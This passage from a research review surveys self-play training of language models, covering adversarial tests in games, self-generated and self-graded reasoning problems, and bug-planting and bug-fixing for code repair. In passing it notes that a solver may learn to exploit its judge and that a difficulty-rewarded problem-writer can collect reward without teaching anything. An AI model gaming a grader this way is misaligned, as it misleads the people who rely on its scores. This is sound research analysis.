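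In larger games, researchers have to train an adversary instead. Two papers describe such tests for players that are not language models. *NashDreamer* (2026) uses ten adversaries for each seat, and *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, a self-play program for Liar's Poker. In a small three-player version of the game, trained opponents won about 1.0 unit per round against an early Solly but only about 0.25 against later versions. Self-play can therefore make a player harder to exploit, at least in a small game.

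### An adversarial test in *Among Us*

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent for a language model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a text version of *Among Us*. Four crewmates try to finish tasks and identify one hidden imposter, who tries to kill them. After a player finds a body, everyone talks and then votes on whom to eject.

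Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates and imposters against earlier versions of each other, then measured how well each version of the crewmates did against an imposter trained to beat it. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled at between 51% and 56%, depending on the training run, and new imposters did not push it much lower. Nobody knows what win rate a perfect team would achieve. The result is evidence of robustness to that kind of adversary, but the imposters came from the same training process as those the crewmates had already faced. KataGo also held up against adversaries it had trained on, then lost to new ones.

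An earlier version of the training produced a failure much more like KataGo's. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped talking in discussions and voted out the only player who spoke, the imposter. In other runs, they stayed in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These strategies won nearly every game at first, but an imposter who knew about them could easily have defeated them by staying silent or staying in the room.

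Sarkar and colleagues fixed this by freezing one crewmate so that it could not adopt the others' habits. They also penalised the models for drifting from the original language model, because otherwise the discussions turned into random text. Pretraining on human language did not prevent either problem by itself.

### Predictable play without self-play

An adversary can also exploit language models that have had no self-play training on the game, so the base-model control matters here too. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six current models a game in which one player, Row, tries to match the choice of the other, Column, who tries to avoid a match. Perfect play requires Row to choose each option half the time, even if Row's prize for matching is larger on one of them. When that prize was eight times the base prize, the models playing Row with reasoning switched on chose that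 option between 95% and 99.7% of the time, much as people do.

An opponent who knew this could always choose the other option. Under Foster's payoffs, against a Row player who picks one option 95% of the time, Column's average winnings would rise from 1.5 to 1.95 base prizes, while Row's would fall from about 1.9 to 1.05. Giving the models a random-number tool helped them follow stated probabilities, but most remained exploitable when they had to choose their own strategy.

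Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, found a cruder fault in some smaller models. With random sampling switched off, one model playing Kuhn poker made the same move whenever it had the same options, whatever card it held. With an earlier version of the prompt, it varied its play much more. An exploitability score would therefore apply only to a particular combination of model, prompt and sampling settings. Kingston and colleagues compared the models' play with a near-perfect strategy but did not compute a best response to the models.

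In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (July 2026), Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi examined how training affects the range of moves a model makes. They used Qwen3-8B and four variants of tic-tac-toe, for which a program can find the best moves. They compared the original model with two fine-tuned versions, each with and without written reasoning. One version learned a single best move for each position, and the other learned all the best moves. For each game, they sampled eight answers in each of 200 positions and measured variety by entropy, which is zero if the model always makes the same move.

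Reasoning lowered the entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons. In the other three, the model was already making the same move nearly every time. Reasoning substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Fine-tuning on a single best move improved accuracy but brought the model close to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few of the many possible kinds of output.

Better play naturally rules out some moves, so Sha and colleagues calculated the greatest entropy possible at each level of accuracy. If a position has n legal moves, of which k are best, and the model chooses a best move with probability p, the maximum is

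H = h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

where h(p) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p. A perfect player with three equally good moves could still have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The fine-tuned models often fell well below the maximum, and did so early in training, before they had become accurate. Training on all the best moves preserved much more variety. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, helped the original model but did little for the version trained on single moves.

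None of this narrowing came from self-play reinforcement learning. The model learned by imitating a program's answers for positions taken from games of random moves. Narrow play is also not necessarily exploitable. A poker player who never varies gives away information about their cards, but a tic-tac-toe player who always makes the same perfect move cannot lose.

Narrow play could still lead to a blind spot if a model were then trained by self-play, because the model would learn from a narrower range of games. This is plausible, but Sha and colleagues did not train their models further by self-play, and nobody has demonstrated the effect.

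## Language models that write and grade their own reasoning problems

In self-play on reasoning, the challenger writes the problems and the verifier grades the answers, so training can go wrong in two ways. The challenger may keep writing the same few kinds of problem, so the solver gets little practice on others, much as KataGo's self-play rarely produced cyclic groups. The verifier may also mark wrong answers as right, so the solver learns those mistakes. Games such as Go and poker don't have this second fault, because their rules determine the winner regardless of what the players believe.

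### Absolute Zero: a computer checks the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles and used a Python interpreter as the verifier. Each problem has three parts: a short program, an input, and the output that the program produces. The solver has to work out one part from the others. In deduction it predicts the output, in abduction it finds a suitable input, and in induction it works out the program. For a deduction problem, the steps are:

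1. The challenger sees some of its earlier problems, with an instruction to write something different. It then writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. If there is no error, the output becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and the share of successes, r, measures how hard the problem is.
4. The challenger's reward is 1 − r, or 0 if the solver always succeeded or always failed.
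5. The solver's reward is 1 if Python finds its answer equal to the true output. Wrong or badly formatted answers incur a penalty.
6. Training updates the model on its work in both roles.

When the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, the challenger receives a reward of 0.875 if one attempt is correct and 0.125 if seven are. The challenger therefore does best by writing the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve.

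Training only on problems the model wrote itself worked well. The average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 15.2 for a version specialised in code, although both had practised only on programs. Larger code models gained more, with overall scores rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The transfer to mathematics is some evidence against severe gaps in coverage, but a benchmark average can rise while performance on one kind of problem falls. The interpreter ensures that answers are correct but not that problems are useful, and the same limitation can arise when a model practises on bugs it has planted itself.

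### R-Zero: the solver votes on the answers

Most mathematics questions cannot be run as programs, so R-Zero, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the interpreter with a majority vote. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes R-Zero's procedure, in which two copies of the same base model become the challenger and the solver and take turns training.

While the challenger trains, the solver stays frozen and answers each question several times. Let s be the share of its answers that agree with the most common one. The challenger's reward is

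min(s, 1 − s) − λ × (questions in the same cluster ÷ questions in the batch)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is largest when exactly half the answers agree, which R-Zero treats as a sign that the question is hard but solvable. The second term discourages repetition. It groups questions by BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases two texts share, and penalises questions in large groups.

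The solver then trains on a new set of questions from the frozen challenger, filtered to those for which s is between 0.3 and 0.8. The most common answer to each question becomes its label, and the solver earns 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 five times, 14 three times and something else twice. The first term of the challenger's reward is then 0.5, the maximum, and 12 becomes the label. If the right answer is 14, training rewards the solver for the wrong answer. The solver's answers may also vary because the question left out necessary information, and R-Zero rewards the challenger as highly for such a question as for a hard one that produces the same variation.

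### Early gains and later losses

R-Zero improves its solver at first, then often makes it worse. Li, He and colleagues tracked R-Zero for five rounds, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked it for ten in *Questioning the Questions*. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Study | Base model | Before training | Round 3 | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 (round 5) |
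| Li, He and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 (round 5) |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.2 | 49.1 | 34.6 (round 10) |

The two studies scored the same untrained 4B model differently, so scores can be compared only within a row. The 4B model lost its gains in both studies, and after ten rounds it scored 11.6 points lower than before training.

The solver's results on fresh questions from its own challenger would not have revealed this, because the challenger adjusts the difficulty to keep the solver near 50% accuracy. Such a score is about as uninformative as a player's score against its own copy. Li, He and colleagues measured this in their improved system, using GPT-4o to supply the correct answers. In each of five rounds, the solver that the challenger had trained against got between 47.0% and 50.5% of the new questions right. On a fixed set of questions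 from the first round, accuracy rose from 47.5% before training to 60.5% after round five.

### Different words, the same skills

Li, He and colleagues attribute R-Zero's decline to a "diversity illusion", in which questions look varied but require the same few skills. This can happen across rounds because R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so the challenger can reuse an earlier round's questions without penalty. It can also happen within a round because R-Zero compares the questions' wording, so the challenger can repeat a problem by changing the phrasing, the numbers or the story.

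For example, the challenger wrote three versions of a problem about counting the arrangements of the letters of MATHEMATICS with no two vowels adjacent. Two other problems could be solved with the same formula. One was to count the ways to paint ten houses in a row in three colours, with neighbours in different colours. The other had twenty houses and ten colours, and its story included a mayor. With h houses and c colours, the first house has c options and each later house has c − 1, so there are c(c − 1)^(h−1) ways, or 1,536 for the first problem.

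To measure repetition between rounds, Li, He and colleagues found the three earlier questions most similar to each new one and asked GPT-4o whether the new question duplicated any of them. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero. R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell during the same training, so by that measure the questions were becoming more varied.

The 84% figure probably overstates real duplication. GPT-4o was instructed to lean towards calling a question a duplicate, and to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core method. The share of duplicates would also probably rise somewhat because the store of earlier questions grows each round. The comparison with the improved system, R-Diverse, is better evidence, because its share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53% under the same judge even though its store was growing too.

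R-Diverse changes how the system measures similarity and how far back it looks. A coding model turns each question into a short Python solution with neutral variable names, and a second model turns that code into a list of numbers, so that similar solutions get similar lists. The system keeps the lists from all earlier rounds. If a is a new question's similarity to its nearest predecessor and m is its average similarity to all of them, the extra penalty is

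0.5 × (a − 0.5) + 0.5 × (m − 0.25)

with a bracket counting as zero if it is negative. A question with a = 0.9 and m = 0.35 would lose 0.25, half of the largest possible reward for difficulty. Earlier questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that it doesn't forget old skills.

After five rounds, the 4B model averaged 52.6 with R-Diverse and 42.9 with R-Zero. Removing the replayed questions lowered the R-Diverse score to 51.2, and removing the memory penalty as well lowered it to 49.6. Going back to comparing the wording of questions gave 50.5. Both changes to the penalty therefore seem to help, which is good evidence that narrow coverage contributes to R-Zero's problems.

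The steady rise that Li, He and colleagues report is less certain. The average rose from 50.7 in round three to 51.6 in round four, but the whole increase came from one contest, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where the score rose from 6.3 to 16.0. The average of the other six benchmarks fell slightly. When Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Diverse themselves for five rounds, its best average was 49.8, only 0.7 points above R-Zero's best, compared with a 3.5-point advantage in the original comparison. R-Diverse may be more useful for preventing a late decline than for reaching a much higher peak score.

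### Spreading questions across topics

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, describes much the same problem as curriculum collapse, but measures coverage by topic instead of by method of solution. His system, Prism, first sorts about 12,500 problems from the MATH dataset, a collection of competition questions, into 128 clusters of similar meaning. It then counts how often the challenger visits each cluster and pays more for questions in neglected ones. The challenger's reward is

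g × (1 + 5e^(−n/N))

where n is the running count for the question's cluster, N is the average count over all clusters, and g depends on difficulty. Difficulty earns the most when three quarters of the solver's answers agree, and nothing outside the range from 50% to 90%. At the ideal difficulty, a question in a cluster that the challenger has never visited earns 6. It would earn about 2.8 in an averagely popular cluster, and 1.25 in one with three times the average count. The counts carry over between rounds, so the challenger cannot collect the bonus again by cycling through the same topics.

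Prism outscored five other self-training systems on six of seven mathematics benchmarks. It beat R-Zero by 4.0 points on questions from the American Mathematics Competitions and by 3.7 on Minerva, a set of scientific and mathematical problems. The gains may not come only from better coverage, since Prism also starts each new challenger from the latest solver and favors easier questions than R-Zero does.

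The map of topics anchors Prism to problems that people wrote, and Mishra acknowledges that Prism is not strictly free of outside data. Prism can detect that the challenger has written too few geometry problems, but it can't detect a kind of problem that is missing from both the challenger's output and the map. In Go, a similar method would help with cyclic groups only if somebody had already put them on the map.

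### Questions without a right answer

In one R-Zero question from round five, a whole number n is "super-divisible" if, for every divisor d of n, dividing φ(n) by d leaves a prime remainder. Here φ(n) is the number of whole numbers up to n that share no factor with n other than 1. The solver must find the smallest super-divisible n with a further property. Li, He and colleagues give the question as an example of growing sophistication. But no super-divisible number exists, because 1 divides every whole number and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime, so any number the solver gives is wrong.

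Li, Huang and colleagues found that badly posed questions are common. They had GPT-5.6-Sol check 200 R-Zero questions from each of five rounds. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter, the share was even lower, at 27.6%. This would be expected if badly posed questions produce the moderate disagreement that the filter selects for.

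To test whether this harms the solver, they trained the 4B model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version, while in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them with as little change in difficulty as possible. The model averaged 46.2 before training, 46.5 after training on the version with invalid questions, and 49.9 after training on the repaired version. The invalid questions therefore removed almost all the benefit of training. A stronger model made the repairs, so the repaired questions may also have been better in other ways, but this is still the most direct evidence that invalid questions harm the solver.

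The questions also became more repetitive. The five most common types made up 17% of R-Zero's training set in the first round and 69% in the fifth. The largest type in the fifth round was spread across 22 BLEU clusters. If those clusters were equal in size, each question of that type would receive one twenty-second of the penalty it would get if they were all in one cluster.

Their own system, R-Quest, addresses both problems. Before self-play begins, the solver learns from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol to reject invalid questions. The challenger then loses reward when most of the solver's responses reject its question. To encourage novelty, a frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the batch, and a single match removes the reward. If a fraction p of the batch shares a question's type, that question's chance of passing is about (1 − p)^8, which is 43%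 when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%.

R-Quest averaged 51.9 in round ten, by which time R-Zero had fallen to 34.6. Performance declined mildly without the novelty check but stayed above the base model's, whereas it collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check. Repetition and invalid questions both hurt performance, but invalid questions seem to do more harm over a long run. Comparing each question with sixteen others instead of eight made the questions more varied but lowered the mathematics scores, perhaps because it also ruled out harder versions of useful problems.

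Even valid questions ended up with wrong labels. By round ten, the majority vote gave the correct answer to 54.7% of R-Quest's valid questions but only 2.1% of R-Zero's, although the two systems had started at similar levels. By then, a solver trained to match R-Zero's labels on these questions was being rewarded almost entirely for wrong answers. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier stage of the decline, in which R-Zero's label accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. In VisPlay, a similar system that also uses images, label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

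Such a decline is not inevitable. *MM-Zero* (2026) describes another image-and-text system that trains without outside data. Its average accuracy was still rising in round five, when it reached 56.6%. But R-Zero was also still improving in round three, so five rounds may be too few to show that a system is stable.

### Self-grading compared with true labels

R-Zero's challenger and its voting can fail together, so it is hard to tell how much harm self-grading does by itself. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) removed the challenger and gave models ready-made logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver reads statements from a group of people and has to work out which are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Every puzzle has a single solution that a program can check.

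The model writes eight answers to each puzzle and judges each one sixteen times. In the main setting, an answer counts as good if the model judges it correct at least 60% of the time, and as bad if the model judges it incorrect at least 60% of the time. The rest are discarded. Training then makes the good answers more likely relative to the bad ones. The comparison models are trained the same way, except that the true solutions are used to determine which answers are good.

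Most of the training used puzzles with two or three people, while the tests used puzzles with two to eight. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Google's Gemma 3 models solved, and how much of the gain from true labels the models achieved with self-grading.

| Model and training | Before | Self-graded | True labels | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, one round | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 13% |
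| 4B, one round | 31.0 | 40.7 | 46.6 | 62% |
| 4B, two stages | 31.0 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 62% |
| 12B, one round with revision | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 87% |

The two-stage training started with easier puzzles, then added puzzles with four or five people. With revision, the model criticized and rewrote its own answers, and training used the cases where it judged that a wrong answer had become right. The true-label figure for the 12B model comes from a single round without revision, so the two methods differ in more than the labels. Revision also helped the 4B model, which reached 42.2%, but not the 1B model. A third round of self-grading on the easier puzzles brought the 4B model to 44.1%.

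The one-round 4B comparison used the same puzzles, so the gap comes from the labels. In a balanced sample of 100 answers, the untrained 4B model accepted 26 of the 50 correct ones and 21 of the 50 wrong ones, little better than guessing. Repeating the judgement and discarding the doubtful cases made this weak signal usable. After a round of training, the model accepted 31 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so its judgement had improved along with its answers. Self-grading evidently does not always reinforce a model's errors, though in Zhou's experiment the model approved more and more answers without getting more of them right. Using a separate judge avoids having the solver grade its own work, but the solver may learn to exploit the judge.

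The errors did no lasting harm here. The 4B model reached 53.3% when it trained first on its own labels and then on true ones, the same as with true labels throughout. These results therefore show that improvement reached a limit, partly because of wrong labels, but performance did not collapse.

The ceiling may also reflect what the model could already do. Qi and colleagues gave the 4B model 32 attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The share of puzzles solved went from 78.0% before training to 78.8% after three rounds, while accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%. Training mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally. Qi and colleagues did not report this measure for the models trained on true labels, so the pattern may be typical of the training method and not specific to self-grading.

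Gains were smaller on general mathematics. After training on 20,000 problems from a broad reasoning collection, the 4B model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on a set of competition problems and stayed at about 89% on grade-school ones. Yu and colleagues found a similar plateau when models learned repeatedly from their own labels. A 7B mathematics model rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further training helped little or made it slightly worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that errors in the labels were accumulating, but the plateau could also mean that the model had learned what it could from its data.

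### A collapse with correct marking

Scores can also collapse when both the problems and the grading are sound. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained models on existing programming problems and checked their code by running it. In one long run, the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Shorter runs with two sizes of model repeatedly showed the same rise and fall. Lin attributes this pattern to excessive training on a narrow set of habits that had earned rewards early on.

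Penalising the model for moving away from an earlier version did not prevent the collapse. Lin also tried GRPO, R-Zero's training algorithm, which scores each answer relative to others for the same problem. Over ten consecutive short runs, it raised the average final success rate from 11.8% to 20.7%. But the model still ended each run about 17 points below its peak, as it had with the simpler algorithm.

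This experiment shows that a rise followed by a collapse is not by itself a sign of narrow coverage or wrong labels. Excessive training may also explain part of R-Zero's decline, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since R-Quest used GRPO for ten rounds with the same number of candidate questions and kept its gains. Improving the questions was enough to prevent the collapse in that case.

### Looking for a blind spot

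R-Zero's solver ended up worse than its base model on the average of seven ordinary benchmarks, so anyone who tested it would have noticed. This late failure is unlike KataGo's blind spot, because KataGo stayed strong in general.

A closer equivalent to the engines' blind spots could exist in a solver that has kept its gains, or in R-Zero's solver at its peak. The repeated questions show that some skills get little practice, but not that the solver fails when it needs them, since pretraining may already have taught them. To find out, researchers could use R-Diverse's method to sort outside problems by the skills they require, then compare the solver with its base model on the skills that self-play rarely exercised. If the solver had improved in general but become worse on those problems, narrow coverage would be the likely cause.

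The closest published comparison does not control for how the models performed before self-play. Qi and colleagues tested two released Absolute Zero models, which solved 5.1% and 8.5% of knights-and-knaves puzzles, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 18.1%. On word problems with tables, the Absolute Zero models scored 68.8% and 78.5%, and the Instruct model scored 91.9%. These look like the gaps that narrow training would leave. However, the Absolute Zero models started from versions of Qwen that had not received the Instruct model's training, and they may have been just as weak on these problems before self-play began.

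## Code repair: training on self-made bugs and testing on human ones

Code repair allows the before-and-after comparison that the Absolute Zero puzzle results lack. A model receives a buggy program and must write a working version. Unit tests run the repaired code and check its behaviour, so wrong labels are much less of a problem than in R-Zero. Researchers can also put different bugs into the same program to see which kinds a self-trained model handles badly. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test self-trained models on bugs they had not produced.

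### One model plants the bugs and fixes them

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model, on 900 Python tasks, each with a description, a correct solution and unit tests. The model is both generator (the challenger) and fixer (the solver), and training repeats these steps:

1. The generator sees the task and its correct solution, and writes four buggy versions. It can change the code however it likes.
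2. The tests run on each version. A bug is valid if the program runs but fails at least one test.
3. The fixer sees the task, the buggy program and the test output, and makes four separate attempts to repair each valid bug.
4. Each repair that passes all the tests earns the fixer 1, and any other earns 0.
5. The generator's reward depends on how many of the four attempts succeeded.

| Result for one bug | Fix rate | Generator's reward |
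|---|---|---|
| Invalid bug | None | −1 |
| No attempt succeeds | 0% | −0.2 |
| One, two or three succeed | 25% to 75% | 1 |
| All four succeed | 100% | −0.2 |

Suppose that the fixer never repairs the first of four bugs, repairs the second in two of its attempts and the third in all of them, and that the fourth bug is invalid. The rewards are −0.2, 1, −0.2 and −1, which average −0.1. Training compares each reward with this average, so bugs like the second become more likely and bugs like the fourth less likely. The rewards for the first and third are only slightly below average, so the likelihood of similar bugs changes little.

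The reward doesn't depend on whether a programmer would ever make such a mistake. It also differs from the reward in Go, where a player does best by finding a move that always wins. Here, a generator loses 0.2 if it finds a bug the fixer can never repair, because four failed attempts give the fixer no success to learn from. This kind of self-play therefore steers the generator away from the fixer's complete blind spots.

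### The same tasks with four kinds of bug

To test the fixer, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench, a benchmark that puts bugs from four sources into the same programming tasks. The main test uses 127 tasks that the model did not see in training. The sources are:

- **Human:** two annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution, imitating mistakes such as a wrong constant or a missing special case.
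- **Human-edited:** GPT-5-mini wrote an incorrect solution, and annotators edited it while keeping it incorrect.
- **Qwen errors:** Qwen2.5-Coder-7B tried to solve the task and failed.
- **gpt-oss errors:** gpt-oss-20b, a stronger open model, tried to solve the task and failed.

One task is to sum each row of a table and then chart a ratio calculated from those sums. The human-edited version charts the wrong quantity, while both models' versions sum the columns instead of the rows.

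Annotators planted the human bugs on purpose rather than making them in ordinary software development, so in that respect the models' errors are more natural. The human bugs were also easier for Anthropic's Sonnet, which fixed 81.1% of them but only 44.9% of each model's errors. A low score on one source of bugs therefore means little without the base model's score for comparison.

### Early gains and a later decline

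The table shows the percentage of bugs that each version of the model fixed in a single attempt. One bug changes the score for its source by about 0.8 percentage points.

| Source of the bugs | Base model | Fixer-only | Standard self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen errors | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
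| gpt-oss errors | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

In the fixer-only version, the base model wrote the bugs and only the fixer learned. Anchored self-play adds outside bugs to the training.

Standard self-play beat the base model on every source of bugs. Choi and colleagues' conclusion that it makes the model worse on human bugs refers to a decline during training. The fix rate rises at first and later falls, most clearly on the human and human-edited bugs. This decline isn't visible in the self-play game itself, where the generator's bugs become harder for a frozen fixer and the fixer gets better at repairing bugs from a frozen generator.

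Choi and colleagues used 81 other tasks to choose which checkpoint to test, so the table probably shows self-play near its best. Standard self-play scored much lower in a separate experiment in the same paper: 31.7% on human bugs, 24.4% on human-edited bugs, 12.6% on Qwen errors and 15.0% on gpt-oss errors. Compared with the base model, it scored 26.6 points lower on human bugs and 5.5 to 8 points higher on the models' errors. Distribution drift would produce this pattern, and a later checkpoint would explain it. However, Choi and colleagues do not explain why the scores differ so much from their main results, so these results are weak evidence of how large the decline is.

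The generator and fixer also had separate weights in that experiment, but the fixer still repaired only 28.5% of human-made bugs, so the low scores do not depend on one network playing both roles. Choi and colleagues attribute the low scores to the reward, which requires a bug to break the tests but not to be realistic.

Other kinds of training can cause similar losses. When Choi and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on bugs from all four sources, the model's fix rate on human bugs fell from 58.3% to 46.5%. Unrealistic training bugs were also a problem before language models were trained by self-play. In *Break-It-Fix-It*, Yasunaga and Liang (2021) noted that models trained to repair artificially corrupted code did not do well on real errors, and added real broken code to the training loop.

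Two further results suggest that self-play does limited harm, at least at the checkpoints tested. With DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B as the base model, self-play lowered the fix rate on human bugs from 51.6% to 50.8%, a difference of about one bug. On DebugBench, a separate collection of 1,340 buggy Python programs, self-play raised the original Qwen model's fix rate from 55.0% to 58.7%. The best-supported reading is that self-play helps for a while, then starts to reduce the model's ability to fix bugs it rarely practises on.

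### Two anchors

Anchored self-play uses a reference pool of 900 bugs, 225 from each of the four sources. The pool comes from training tasks, so it contains none of the test bugs. The pool affects both roles.

For the generator, it provides a **similarity reward**. The system compares edits through lists of numbers, much as R-Diverse compares solutions, and measures how close a generated edit is to the five most similar edits in the pool. For a valid bug, the generator's reward becomes

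difficulty reward + 0.2 × (similarity − recent average similarity)

with a limit on the size of the bracket. If a bug of suitable difficulty has a similarity of 0.7 and the recent average is 0.5, the reward is 1.04 instead of 1. This looks too small to matter. But when all four bugs for a task are suitably difficult, similarity is the only difference between their rewards, so it determines which of them training favours.

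The system sometimes gives the fixer a reference bug instead of a generated one. The generator does not learn from these cases, because it did not write the bug. When Choi and colleagues let the generator learn from them, the average fix rate fell from 36.1% to 33.6%.

Anchored self-play fixed an average of 7.0 percentage points more bugs than standard self-play and was steadier over training. The gain was about 11 points on the models' errors but only 3.4 points on the two sources of bugs that originated with humans. On the purely human bugs, it was 1.3 points, or fewer than two of the 127 bugs. The anchors therefore helped most with errors that the model had been very bad at fixing, rather than with the human bugs that motivated them.

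Each anchor alone raised the average only slightly, from 29.1% to 29.5% with reference bugs mixed in and to 30.9% with the similarity reward. Choi and colleagues think the two solve different problems, since the similarity reward makes the generated bugs more realistic and the reference bugs give the fixer steady practice while the generator changes.

The model's scores also depended on which bugs were in the pool. When the pool held only human and human-edited bugs, the model fixed 67.5% of human bugs but 11.8% of Qwen errors and 11.0% of gpt-oss errors. Similarly, when KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to its self-play, an earlier form of anchor, this mainly protected it against the kinds of attack they had included. But the code model transferred more of what it learned to kinds of bugs missing from its pool. A pool containing only models' errors raised its score on human-edited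 bugs to 41.7%, higher than the mixed pool did.

The pool and the test used the same four sources, which favours anchored self-play. On DebugBench, anchored self-play reached 60.3%, only 1.6 points above standard self-play. Outside data clearly helps on the kinds of bug it contains, but there is less evidence of a large benefit on other kinds.

### Self-play in real repositories

Self-play looks more successful on whole software projects. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Meta model to plant and repair bugs in real code repositories. The model had to work out how to run each project's tests, create a bug that broke some of them, and weaken the tests to hide it. It then received the requirements it had removed from the tests and had to repair the code.

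The model's scores rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. Throughout training, it did better than a version trained on issues and tests from human developers. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so these results are good evidence of improvement outside the training distribution.

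The generator in this system makes bugs in ways that tie them to real code:

- It removes whole files or sections, so the solver has to work out what the missing code did.
- It undoes changes from the project's history, which can bring back mistakes that developers really made.
- The solver's failed repairs become new bugs, so training includes errors that nobody planted deliberately.

The system also requires each bug to affect a minimum number of files. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Training on these bugs produced the smallest improvement. Removing code worked better, and combining removal with historical changes worked best.

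By contrast, rewarding the generator for the difficulty of its bugs worked only slightly better than rewarding it just for valid ones. The difficulty reward was 1 − 1.8s when a share s of the repair attempts succeeded. With eight attempts, a bug earned 0.775 if one succeeded and −0.575 if seven did. This suggests that the source of the bugs matters more than precise control of their difficulty.

But restricting the generator is not enough by itself. Choi and colleagues also tried self-play in which the generator could make only a fixed set of small code changes. The trained model fixed 59.8% of human bugs, slightly more than the base model, but did worse than the base model on the other three sources. Simple rules for changing code seem to lack the variety found in real code and its history.

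In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage without self-play. They had Claude Sonnet 4 either plant bugs on purpose or add new features to a project, and kept the cases where a new feature accidentally broke existing tests. The deliberate bugs fell mostly into a few types, while the accidental ones were spread across types much as real bugs are. Training on 1,200 solutions to accidental bugs gave results about 2% better than training on roughly twice as many solutions to deliberate ones. The accidental bugs were still unrealistic in size, involving changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for the fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

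Wei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to limit self-play. In Go, a player can succeed only by beating its opponent, so more self-play should in principle bring both sides closer to perfect play. But a problem-writer whose reward depends on difficulty can succeed without teaching the solver anything new. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, the problem-writer can keep making the numbers longer as the solver improves and never set another kind of problem. In code repair, it could hide one type of bug in increasingly confusing code. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing the problems on varied real code and stopping before the problem-writer moves far from its original instructions.

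### Results from 2026

In *Socratic-SWE*, Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026) adapted several self-play methods to code repositories and gave each the same 9-billion-parameter model and the same amount of training data. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the model scored 42.6 before training.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 43.2 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
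| SPIRAL | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| Absolute Zero | 44.2 | 45.0 | 44.4 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 44.2 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| Socratic-SWE | 46.2 | 48.4 | 50.4 |

The two methods designed for repositories kept improving, while the other three peaked and then declined, though only R-Zero ended below the base model. The declines for SPIRAL and Absolute Zero amount to two or three of the benchmark's 500 problems, well within the noise that Wei and colleagues report for this test.

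Socratic-SWE summarises the solver's past failures and successes and uses the summaries to write new repair tasks. It rewards tasks that would change the solver in the same direction as training on a fixed set of trusted problems, which the solver does not train on directly. Its gains had nearly stopped by round five, when it scored 52.0 and Self-play SWE-RL scored 48.0. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed collection of repositories, which was exposing few new weaknesses to target.

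*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines bugs from which self-play learns nothing. In a preliminary test, the student model failed all four attempts on 47 of 63 generated bugs, and a stronger, frozen teacher model repaired 17 of those 47 at least once. SWE-growth trains the student on such repairs before returning to reinforcement learning. It generates its bugs from 101 issues that developers had already resolved. The student's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, compared with 29.1% for self-play without a teacher, so the extra gain depends partly on help from a stronger model.

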